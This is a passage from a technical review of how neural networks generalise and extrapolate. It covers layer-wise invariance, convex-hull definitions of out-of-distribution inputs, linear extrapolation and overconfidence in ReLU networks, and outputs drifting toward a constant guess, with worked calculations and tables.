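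The 2013 calculation used frames similar to the training speech, so it could not show whether the shrinkage continues elsewhere. Novak and colleagues found that it weakens away from the training data, at least in fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. They also found that networks with ReLU units tended to be less sensitive than networks with HardSigmoid units, which saturate, so saturation is not the only way for a network to become insensitive to small changes.

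Across thousands of such networks, a lower Jacobian norm went with better accuracy on new images. Training on randomly assigned labels made the networks more sensitive, and training on shifted copies of the images made them less so. Petrini and colleagues found that more accurate networks responded more strongly to small random noise, which is nearly the opposite result. Unlike the first study, theirs mostly tested convolutional networks, added noise of a fixed size, and divided the resulting change by the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the disagreement, but together they suggest that low sensitivity to noise is not a reliable sign of a good network.

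### Do deeper layers suppress the right changes?

A more informative test compares the response to irrelevant changes with the response to arbitrary changes of the same size. Petrini and colleagues did this with diffeomorphisms, smooth deformations that slightly shift parts of an image. They divided the mean squared change in the output after a deformation by the mean squared change after random noise of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that deformations move the output as far as noise does, and a ratio of 0.01 means that they move it only a tenth as far. Halving every output leaves the ratio unchanged, so it avoids the scaling problem in the 2013 distances between wideband and narrowband speech.

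Before training, the ratio was about 1 at every depth. After training, it decreased steadily from layer to layer in the networks that Petrini and colleagues measured layer by layer, and it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 at the output of modern convolutional networks. Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate on new images was roughly 0.2 times the square root of the ratio. By this formula, a network with a ratio of 0.01 would misclassify about 2% of new images, and one with a ratio of 1 about 20%. The correlation was 0.97 on logarithmic scales, but this doesn't establish that the invariance causes the accuracy.

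The exception was a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 64 units, whose ratio at the output rose during training. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that fully connected networks can learn to ignore fixed directions in the input but may do poorly with rotations and smooth deformations. The 2013 speech networks were also fully connected, which is a reason for caution in generalising from them. However, they were much larger and learned from far more examples of a different kind of data, so the image result may not apply to them.

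Petrini also suggests why invariance should develop over several layers. Many objects consist of parts that are made of smaller parts, and each part can take several interchangeable forms. Deep networks trained on artificial data with this structure learned to ignore the choice of form layer by layer, while shallow networks did not. On this account, a layer can discard a variation only after the layers below have recognised the parts it belongs to.

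In most measurements of image networks, invariance grows with depth, but the amount depends on the design. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two kinds of network that learned without labels. Their score compares a unit's response to transformed versions of its preferred inputs with its response to random inputs. In stacked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, the average score rose only modestly over three layers. The deeper layers gained invariance to rotation but lost a little invariance to shifts. In a convolutional deep belief network, which has some invariance to shifts built in, scores rose by 38% to 80% from the first layer to the second. The largest increase, from 10.7 to 19.3, was for objects turning in three dimensions, which the design does not handle automatically. Some of the increase may be because units in the second layer covered a larger part of the image.

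*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures invariance and equivariance separately. The equivariance score is high if a linear formula can convert a layer's representation of the original image into its representation of the transformed one. The invariance score also requires the spatial layout of the representation to stay the same. The images were rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and resized by up to 10%. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, equivariance started at about 0.95 and decreased with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. The early layers thus retain information about how the image was transformed, and the later layers gradually lose it. In a separate comparison, adding similarly transformed images to the training data raised the invariance of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41.

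Lin and colleagues found different patterns in other network designs. The table shows three networks from their early layers to the output. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, and an MLP-Mixer alternates between combining information across patches and within them.

| Network | Equivariance | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | falls from 0.94 to 0.51 | low in the middle layers, 0.14 at the output |
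| MLP-Mixer | rises from 0.36 to about 0.60 | rises from 0.03 to 0.12, then settles near 0.09 |
| Vision transformer | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | between 0.03 and 0.06 at most depths |

The transformer's low invariance is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues compared the representations of the patches and left out the class token, an extra vector from which such networks usually compute their answer. The patches may keep track of position while the class token becomes invariant.

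Searches by Tausani and colleagues suggest which kinds of variation disappear at which depth. When they looked for images with very different pixels but the same final response, the images they found differed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they instead maximised the difference in a middle layer, the images differed mainly in texture, and for a late layer they differed in pose. Differences in pose apparently survive into the late layers, and only the last steps before the output remove them.

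*Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) describes similar changes in networks trained to recognise spoken words. From layer to layer, a linear classifier could separate the words more easily, and information about the speaker faded. Speakers differ by far more than the small changes in the 2013 calculation, so trained networks can also remove larger differences if the training data include them.

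### What untrained networks already do

Small input changes can shrink from layer to layer even in an untrained network, so shrinkage alone is not evidence of learning. Consider a ReLU network whose layers have 2,048 units and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. If half of the units are active, each layer reduces a typical small change to about 64% of its length, and six layers reduce it to about 7%. The network also shrinks the differences between classes. A study of learned invariance therefore needs to measure the same network before training.

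Quiroga and colleagues made this comparison for a small convolutional network. For each unit, they divided the variance of its output across transformed copies of an image by the variance across different images, so a low value indicates invariance. They tested rotations, shifts and changes of size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The way invariance varied from layer to layer was nearly identical among thirty untrained networks with different random weights, and also among thirty trained ones.

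Training changed the profile mainly in the last convolutional layers and the fully connected layers above them, where the values mostly fell. Nearly all the change happened in the first one or two passes through the training data. Quiroga and colleagues describe the trained profile in one place as different from the untrained one and in another as quite similar to it. Both descriptions fit a profile that the network's design largely determines and that training adjusts near the top. For example, the network's pooling layers keep only the largest of four neighbouring values, which removes some information about position whatever the weights are.

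This seems to conflict with the result of Petrini and colleagues, who found no special treatment of deformations at any depth before training. But the two measures have different baselines. If a network passed on every change in proportion to its size, it would score 1 at every depth in the comparison with random noise. In the comparison with other images, it would score the same as the raw pixels, which is already low if transformed copies of an image resemble each other more than different images do. So part of the invariance in the untrained profile may come from the images themselves.

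In the speech experiments of *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, trained networks made words easier to separate, but networks with random weights did not.

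## When is a test input really outside the training data?

Novak and colleagues found that networks are less sensitive to small input changes near their training images than away from them. Any such claim needs a rule for what counts as "away". The best-known rule counts an input as outside the training data if it lies outside the convex hull of that data. This rule is exact and easy to apply, but it counts almost every test image as outside.

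### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For example, the hull of three training points in a plane, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), is the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 1) lies inside it, because it equals ½ of the first point plus ¼ of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside, because it would need a weight of ¾ on both the second and the third point, which adds up to 1.5.

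Balestriero and colleagues call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the hull of the training data or on its boundary, and extrapolation otherwise. With a single input variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. The definition works well for problems with few variables. For example, *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) uses the hull of a set of particle-physics measurements to decide where to use a fitted statistical model, because the model had performed poorly beyond the measured range.

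Applying the rule doesn't require constructing the hull. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) used a standard optimisation program to search for suitable weights. If none exist, the point is outside.

### Why new inputs fall outside in many dimensions

Suppose that each input consists of d independent numbers, and that n training inputs and one new input all come from the same distribution. For any one of the d numbers, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. It is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the largest with the same probability, so it falls within the range of the training values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). All d numbers fall within their ranges with probability

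((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

For n = d = 1,000, each number has a 99.8% chance of being in range, but the chance that all of them are in range is only 13.5%.

These ranges form a box, and the hull is smaller than the box. The point (3, 3) in the earlier example is inside the box but outside the triangle. With 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the hull has no volume, just as two points in a plane span a line segment, which has no area, so a new point drawn from a continuous distribution has zero chance of landing in it.

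The amount of training data needed to enclose a new point in the hull can grow exponentially with dimension. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for n training points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point from the ball almost certainly falls inside the hull if n is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if n is below it. This threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, and 11 trillion for 100, though these values are only a guide because the theorem describes the limit of many dimensions.

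Real images are far from evenly spread, but Balestriero and colleagues show that whether their regularities help bring new images inside the hull of the training data depends on the kind of regularity. If the data lie in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number of training points needed for a new point to fall inside the hull stays the same however many dimensions surround the subspace. If they lie on a curve that bends through all d dimensions, the number grows exponentially with d, even though a single number specifies the position on the curve. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) had already noted that ordinary test data require extrapolation in this sense, and illustrates the problem with a circle. A new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the others, because straight lines between points on the circle cut across its interior.

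Balestriero and colleagues tested photographs and handwritten digits using either a patch from the centre of each image or a shrunken copy. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as they included more pixels, and was negligible well before they reached the full image. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 units at random from the 512 in a late layer of ResNet-18. When the network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull for 10 units, 26% for 20 and 1% for 30. Adding the remaining units cannot raise the share, since any weights that reproduce an input on all 512 units also reproduce it on 30 of them.

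They concluded that networks in practical use almost always extrapolate, and that extrapolation in this sense is no sign of poor performance.

### How far outside, and in which coordinates?

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, reported that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the training images. In CIFAR-10, the most distant test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. By comparison, pairs of training images were 4,838 units apart on average and 13,621 at most. When he shuffled the pixel values, the test images were much further from the hull, so the real test images are clearly related to the training images.

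Yousefzadeh also computed the smallest change that would move a test image onto the hull, and found that it visibly altered the object in the picture, so the distance is not negligible. He therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as asking a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to classify a handwritten digit. He gives no exact boundary between the two, and says that drawing one in pixel space is difficult because moving a cat across the picture changes many pixels without changing what it shows.

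Bonnasse-Gahot seems to contradict both studies. He trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last hidden layer, which had 128 units. He trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 outputs into a short code and reconstructs them from it. With a code of eight numbers, and sometimes only four, the reconstructed outputs gave the same classification accuracy as the originals. In codes of two to eight numbers, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

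The results for CIFAR-10 fit together once they are arranged by the number of dimensions:

| Study | Coordinates | Dimensions | Test images inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefzadeh | pixels | 3,072 | none |
| Yousefzadeh | late layer of a ResNet | 64 | none |
| Balestriero and colleagues | random units of ResNet-18 | 30 | 0% |
| Balestriero and colleagues | random units of ResNet-18 | 20 | 21% |
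| Balestriero and colleagues | random units of ResNet-18 | 10 | 92% |
| Bonnasse-Gahot | autoencoder code | 16 | about half |
| Bonnasse-Gahot | autoencoder code | 2 to 8 | almost all |

Most of the disagreement comes from the number of dimensions, and the rest comes from the autoencoder's ability to follow curved surfaces. The choice of layer doesn't explain it, since all three studies used layers close to the output. Bonnasse-Gahot gives the example of two units that respond most strongly at different positions along a line. As an input moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve. A test input halfway between two training inputs is inside their hull on the line, but outside it in the plane of the two responses. Yousefzadeh found no evidence of a low-dimensional surface on which the network's task would be interpolation, but he had tested whether inputs were inside the hull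 only in the layers' original coordinates, where such a surface could go unnoticed.

Bonnasse-Gahot's result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because in so few dimensions, most test points fall inside the training set's hull for nearly any data set. When Balestriero and colleagues reduced raw pixels to ten numbers with a random linear formula, with no learning involved, 81% to 89% of test images were inside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot's contribution is to show that a handful of numbers retains everything the classifier uses. A short code can also omit real differences. If a digit recogniser receives a photograph of a cat, it still produces a code, which can lie among the codes for digits.

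The sine-wave experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows that whether a test point is outside the convex hull of the training data can be an arbitrary result of how the input is encoded. When the input is x, new points between −π and π are inside the hull. When the input is the pair (sin x, cos x), the same points lie on a circle and are therefore outside the hull, yet the network was equally accurate on them.

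### Does it matter whether an input is inside?

About half of the test images were inside the hull in the 16-number codes, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them directly with the images outside it. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly far better than hull membership did, and the effect of hull membership varied across networks and data sets. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while images inside it but far from any training image were misclassified more often. The pattern was less clear for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly in general.

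Outside image recognition, the convex hull of the training data has more predictive value. Barbiero and colleagues tested three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network, on 109 data sets with between 2 and 3,758 variables. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
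|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

These differences may also be due to distance from the training points. Points inside a hull tend to be closer to training points, as Bonnasse-Gahot found for his networks. Barbiero and colleagues did not separate the effect of distance from that of being inside the hull, and they note that a point just outside the hull could be easier to predict than one in a sparse region inside it.

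### Other ways to draw the boundary

**Support.** The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. Unlike the hull, it can have holes. *Everything all at once* (2025), which studies mixtures of pesticides and other exposures, warns that regions inside a seven-dimensional hull may contain few observations or none. The support can also exclude unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. In an experiment with 40 input variables, *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) trains models on inputs in which only one variable at a time is nonzero, apart from a little noise, and tests them on inputs in which many are. To succeed, a model must infer the joint effects from the separate ones.

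Researchers can't observe the support of the training distribution, only a finite sample from it. The literal definition can also be useless. In the 40-variable experiment, the noise follows a bell curve, which gives every possible input a nonzero probability density, so no test input is outside the support. In practice, researchers have to ask where training data are reasonably dense, which requires a threshold.

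**Distance to the nearest training input** is a graded criterion, and it predicted errors in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments. But it depends on the choice of coordinates, just as the hull does. Yousefzadeh found that the training image nearest to a test image in pixel space usually differed from it in ways unrelated to the object. Distances in a late layer are more meaningful, but they depend on the network being tested. If the network is insensitive to the property that makes an input unfamiliar, the distance will be small. All of Bonnasse-Gahot's test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so his result shows which ordinary images are difficult, but not whether distance predicts errors when the test and training distributions differ.

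Other criteria based on the network have the same weakness. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how well an input is covered by the regions in which a network's class prediction stays the same. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it found about 10% coverage of CIFAR-10 photographs, well above its 1% threshold.

**A classifier that separates training data from test data.** Researchers can mix the two sets and train a second model to predict which set each input came from. If its accuracy on held-out inputs is no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the sets. Kang and colleagues score test sets this way. The method fits the usual definition of out-of-distribution data, which *ODP-Bench* (2025) also uses, but it also detects differences that don't require extrapolation. In the earlier example, women make up a tenth of the training recordings and half of the test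 recordings. With equal numbers of recordings from each set, a classifier can reach 70% accuracy by labeling women's recordings "test" and men's "training", even if no test voice is unusual.

The classifier's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. For a woman's voice, the correct probability that the input came from the test set is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. This probability approaches 100% only where there are almost no training data. Even then, the difference may be harmless, as when every test image has a small logo in the corner.

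A researcher can define "outside the training data" by a named property, such as bandwidth, noise level or rotation angle, recording which values occur in training and testing on others. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) does this with the formula y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃. All three inputs lie between 0 and 1 in training, between 0.8 and 1.5 in the mild extrapolation test, and between 1.3 and 2 in the strong one. The basic tree model cannot predict a value outside the range of y in its training data, which ends near 6. The true values in the strong test start at 7.8, so every prediction is too low.

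Naming the factor that differs from the training data also lets an experimenter test whether it caused a failure. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network on stained tissue samples. Its accuracy was 98.5% on familiar data and 68.2% on out-of-distribution data. Standardising the stain colours raised out-of-distribution accuracy to 94.1%, so colour differences evidently caused most of the drop.

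This criterion only covers factors that someone has thought of. Checking the range of each factor separately also misses new combinations. For example, a speech recogniser's training data may include recordings with street noise and recordings from a cheap microphone, but none with both.

### What "networks cannot extrapolate" has to mean

The claim that networks fail outside the training data is false if "outside" means outside the convex hull of that data. Practically all ordinary test images are outside the hull, and image networks classify most of them correctly. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) is right that interpolation between training images, in the strict sense, cannot account for this success. But defining extrapolation as prediction outside the hull makes nearly every prediction extrapolation, so the definition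 cannot distinguish the predictions that fail from those that succeed.

*Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) argues that the boundary between inputs inside and outside the training data disappears when a network learns from very many kinds of data in a very high-dimensional space. It is harder to name something absent from such data, but a factor can still vary over only a limited range in them, and the network's performance beyond that range still has to be tested.

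If an input counts as "outside" whenever the network fails on it, the statement that networks fail outside their training data is true by definition. To avoid this, the experimenter has to fix the boundary before testing, for example by setting a range for a named factor. A test can also be difficult simply because its inputs contain less information, as when noise drowns out speech. To check for this, the experimenter needs to train a second network on values outside that range. The 2013 narrowband test included such a network, and it avoided most of the errors that the first network made when frequencies were missing.

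Even in this sense, "cannot" is too strong. A straight line fitted to the three-variable data above would predict the strong test almost perfectly, because the true formula is a straight-line relation. Engelke and colleagues make the general point that data contain no information about regions without data, so any guarantee there has to come from an additional assumption. Their own field relies on a fairly mild one. For most common distributions, the amounts by which rare values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a single family of curves:

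P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Statisticians estimate σ and γ from the largest observations and then apply the formula to larger values. If σ is 0.5 metres and γ is 0.1 for a river's floods, about one in 110 floods above the threshold will exceed it by more than 3 metres, even if no recorded flood has.

An ordinary network has no comparable assumption about bandwidth or noise. Good accuracy within the range of a factor seen in training therefore gives no assurance of good accuracy outside that range, unless the network's design or its other training data supply the missing assumption.

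## What does a network output far from its training data?

Even where nobody has deliberately built in an assumption, a network's design shapes how its output continues beyond the training data. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this:

f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 1)

The ReLU network f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) matches x² exactly at 0, 1 and 2, and errs by at most 0.25 between them. Above x = 1, both units are active and the output is the straight line 3x − 2, so at x = 10 the network outputs 28 instead of 100.

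More units would improve the fit between 0 and 2 but would barely help at x = 10. With a bend every 0.5, the largest error between 0 and 2 falls to 0.0625. The last piece has a slope of 3.5, which gives 32 at x = 10. Even a perfect fit between 0 and 2 would end with a slope of 4 and give 36, unless the network bent again between 2 and 10.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Larger ReLU networks behave in the same way. They divide the input space into a finite number of convex, flat-sided regions, and within each region the output follows a linear formula, Vx + a. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input moving straight away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Because the regions are convex, a straight path cannot return to one it has left, so it eventually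 runs out of new regions to enter. From then on, the output changes at a constant rate as the input moves farther out.

This argument doesn't reveal how far out the last bend lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what happens closer to the data. They define the extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs outside the support of the training distribution:

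E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P

Here f is the network, g is the true function, ℓ is the loss, and P is a distribution over inputs outside the support of the training distribution. The error therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of P.

Their first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared loss in an idealised setting known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The layer is infinitely wide, its weights start at random values of a certain scale, and gradient descent moves them in infinitely small steps. Take any direction v and the point tv, which lies further out as t grows. Then for any further step h in that direction,

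f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β h as t → ∞

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The theorem also bounds the difference between the network's slope and β at distance t, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Trained networks became linear closer to the training data than the theorem requires. Xu and colleagues trained networks of various depths and widths, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The R² was above 0.99 in every case (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the average). The networks therefore failed to extrapolate a quadratic function, a sum of cosines and a sum of square roots, all of which curve.

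Networks with other units fail differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (*Exactness at Inference*, 2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of 64 hidden units. With sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many transformers use, the output kept growing, but only linearly, on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200, where the true value is 40,000, the GELU network gave about 1,100 and 1,180.

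Although a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, the network's output grew on both sides, because some units produced growth on the left and others on the right. In a further test with 15 GELU networks, 14 diverged on both sides.

Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their activation functions resemble the target function. A two-layer network whose units square the weighted sum of their inputs extrapolated a quadratic function correctly. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of x.

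### When the straight line is correct

The absolute value |x| equals relu(x) + relu(−x), so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a network trained on an interval around 0 extrapolates |x| with almost no error. This works only if the training data contains every bend in the target. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them gives it no information about where the others are.

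A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is y = x and every training input is positive. The functions x and relu(x) both fit the data perfectly, but at x = −5 the first gives −5 and the second gives 0.

The second theorem by Xu and colleagues gives a condition that rules this out. If the target is a linear function βᵀx, and the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, then the idealised network converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows, no matter how far from the data. A small cube around the origin is one such set.

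The condition is stricter than for ordinary linear regression, which can identify a linear function of d inputs from d independent examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the ReLU network can learn such a function from 2d examples if these are d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. In experiments, the extrapolation error was much larger when some inputs took only positive or only negative values in training, or when one input never varied. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly to them.

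### Building the nonlinear step into the network

Most practical tasks are not linear, but some consist of linear steps joined by a simple nonlinear one. Xu and colleagues argue that a network can extrapolate on such tasks if its designer supplies the nonlinear step.

They tested this with graph neural networks, which take graphs (nodes connected by edges) as input. The network keeps a vector for each node and updates it repeatedly. In each update, a small ordinary network processes the node together with each neighbour and the edge between them, and a fixed rule, usually a sum, combines the results.

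One task was to find the shortest path from a starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating the update

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

where d(u) is the distance to node u and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. Suppose that a node has two neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with connecting edges of length 4 and 1. Its own distance becomes the smaller of 7 and 6. A graph network that adds up its neighbours' results has to approximate the minimum with ReLU units. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear and works just as well for distances in the thousands.

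Networks with the minimum built in did better on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths. Building it in made less difference on familiar graphs, where an ordinary network can approximate the minimum well enough.

Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for another task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Networks that use sums do not extrapolate well on this task. An idealised one-layer network that takes a maximum does learn it, if all nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough. Rings of nodes are not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two neighbours and the answer is always 2. In the experiments, errors were higher after training on rings.

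The designer can also put the nonlinear step into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network an extra vector for each pair of bodies:

m (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖³

Here x and x′ are the positions of the two bodies and m is the mass of the second. The network already received all masses and positions, so this added no information. But it left only linear steps to learn, and the network extrapolated better to unfamiliar masses and distances. The sine and cosine inputs in the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues helped for a similar reason.

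However, someone has to know the nonlinear step in advance. Physics provides a formula for gravity, but designers have no comparably simple one for recognising speech in street noise. Rocha and colleagues go further, claiming that a model extrapolates only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data.

### High confidence far from the data

Linear growth makes a classifier overconfident. Suppose the totals for two classes differ by 0.5 on some input, which gives the higher one a probability of 62%. If the difference grows in proportion to the input, multiplying the input by ten raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. Multiplying it by twenty raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%.

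Hein and colleagues prove that as almost any input to a ReLU classifier is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, the probability of one class approaches 1. The theorem only requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes within a region where the network is linear. It also covers convolutional networks and, unlike the theorems of Xu and colleagues, makes no assumptions about width or training. A common correction, dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, doesn't prevent this overconfidence because the differences between logits still grow without limit.

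The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range. To measure how much scaling the effect needs, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%, so overconfidence can also occur within that range.

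The next table shows the average confidence on images of ordinary scale. Both networks distinguish ten classes, so an uninformed guess would have a confidence of 10%.

| Test images | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Unrelated collection | 65.4% (clothing) | 80.0% (house numbers) |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Noise altered to maximise confidence | 100% | 100% |

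Hein and colleagues reduced this confidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising the network for giving any class a higher probability than the others on them. They also trained on noise that had been slightly altered to raise the confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence then fell to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, while its error rate on ordinary test images changed little. Its confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from different classes. Scaling still produced 99.9% confidence, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

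A different architecture can prevent high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit's response depends on the input's distance from one training example and fades to zero as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives all classes almost equal probability when the input is far from every training example.

### Drift towards a constant guess

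Although confidence on unfamiliar images was too high, it was mostly lower than on familiar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this is part of a wider pattern. As inputs differ more from the training data, a network's outputs tend to move towards the best constant guess, the single output c that minimises the average training loss when the network ignores its input:

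c = the value that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

With the usual classification loss, the best constant guess assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common digits. With squared error, the best constant guess is the average of the training targets. If the network predicts a bell curve, it is a curve centered on that average with a large spread.

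Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a test set from the training data, and used it to measure how unfamiliar the test set was. Their OOD score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. It ranges from 0.5, when the classifier detects no difference, to 1, when it separates the two sets perfectly. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the network will fail, as with the women's voices in the earlier example.

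The experiments covered eight training datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. The test sets contained artificial corruptions such as blur, or natural differences such as sketches in place of photographs. The networks included convolutional networks and a transformer, and were trained with three losses. In nearly all cases, the networks' outputs were closer to the best constant guess on test sets with higher OOD scores.

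The product reviews are weaker evidence than the rest. To increase the difference from the training data, Kang and colleagues kept only unfamiliar reviews that a model had misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the average output towards the constant guess.

### Why the biases take over

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how each layer combines weights and biases. In trained networks, a layer's weights W respond strongly to only a few directions, and the representations φ it receives for training inputs lie largely along these directions. The representations of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with them.

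Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1, 0) and a bias of 1. A familiar input produces the representation (3, 3, 0), and an unfamiliar one produces (1, 1, 4). The two vectors have the same length, but their weighted sums are 6 and 2. Adding the bias gives totals of 7 and 3, so the bias contributes a seventh of the first and a third of the second. When the bias's share grows like this in several layers, the biases largely determine the output.

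Kang and colleagues measured each step in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs. The overlap with the weights decreased as rotation or noise increased, and the weighted sums Wφ shrank in the later layers. When they set Wφ to zero in a late layer and let the biases determine the rest, the output was close to the best constant guess. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

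Their theory explains part of this. For very deep and wide ReLU networks with two classes, they show that training tends to produce weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction, so a representation outside that direction nearly vanishes in the next layer. They also study a network whose only bias is at the output. Training sets this bias in proportion to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the class boundary. The bias matches the best constant guess only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

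Without biases, the output would approach zero as the signal fades. This makes no difference for a classifier with equally common classes, since equal logits give equal probabilities. But a network that predicts a person's age would drift towards 0 rather than the average age.

The drift toward the best constant guess is a tendency, and Kang and colleagues report exceptions. For example, adversarial changes to handwritten digits made the representations larger and moved the outputs away from that guess. Presumably the search for an effective change finds directions to which the weights respond strongly.

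The other exception occurred in networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant guess, but scattering bright and dark pixels over them moved the estimates further from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A corruption that resembles a useful feature can therefore strengthen the signal, and no known rule predicts which corruptions will do this.

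### Using the drift to abstain

If the best constant guess is also a cautious decision, a network may become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without a detector for them. Kang and colleagues tested this with a classifier that could abstain. The reward was +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction.

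If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −4, always naming the same one of ten equally common classes scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant guess is to abstain. On four image datasets, the network abstained more often as the test images became less familiar. It scored about as well as a standard classifier on familiar images and increasingly better on unfamiliar ones. The standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training examples.

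That makes the standard classifier a weak baseline. Naming a class that is correct with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 80%. A standard classifier could follow this rule using its own probabilities. Kang and colleagues included such a rule as an upper benchmark, after correcting the probabilities with the unfamiliar test data, and it earned somewhat more than their network. Their comparison doesn't include the rule with uncorrected probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the reward predictions add. They say that better methods for abstaining probably exist.

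The approach can also fail on inputs that are exceptions to the drift toward a constant. An input that strengthens the signal, as the scattered pixels did, could lead the network to name a class when it should abstain. When the constant is an ordinary-looking number, the drift can hide a failure because, as Rocha and colleagues note, a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than one that grows without limit.

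### Scaling an input and corrupting it

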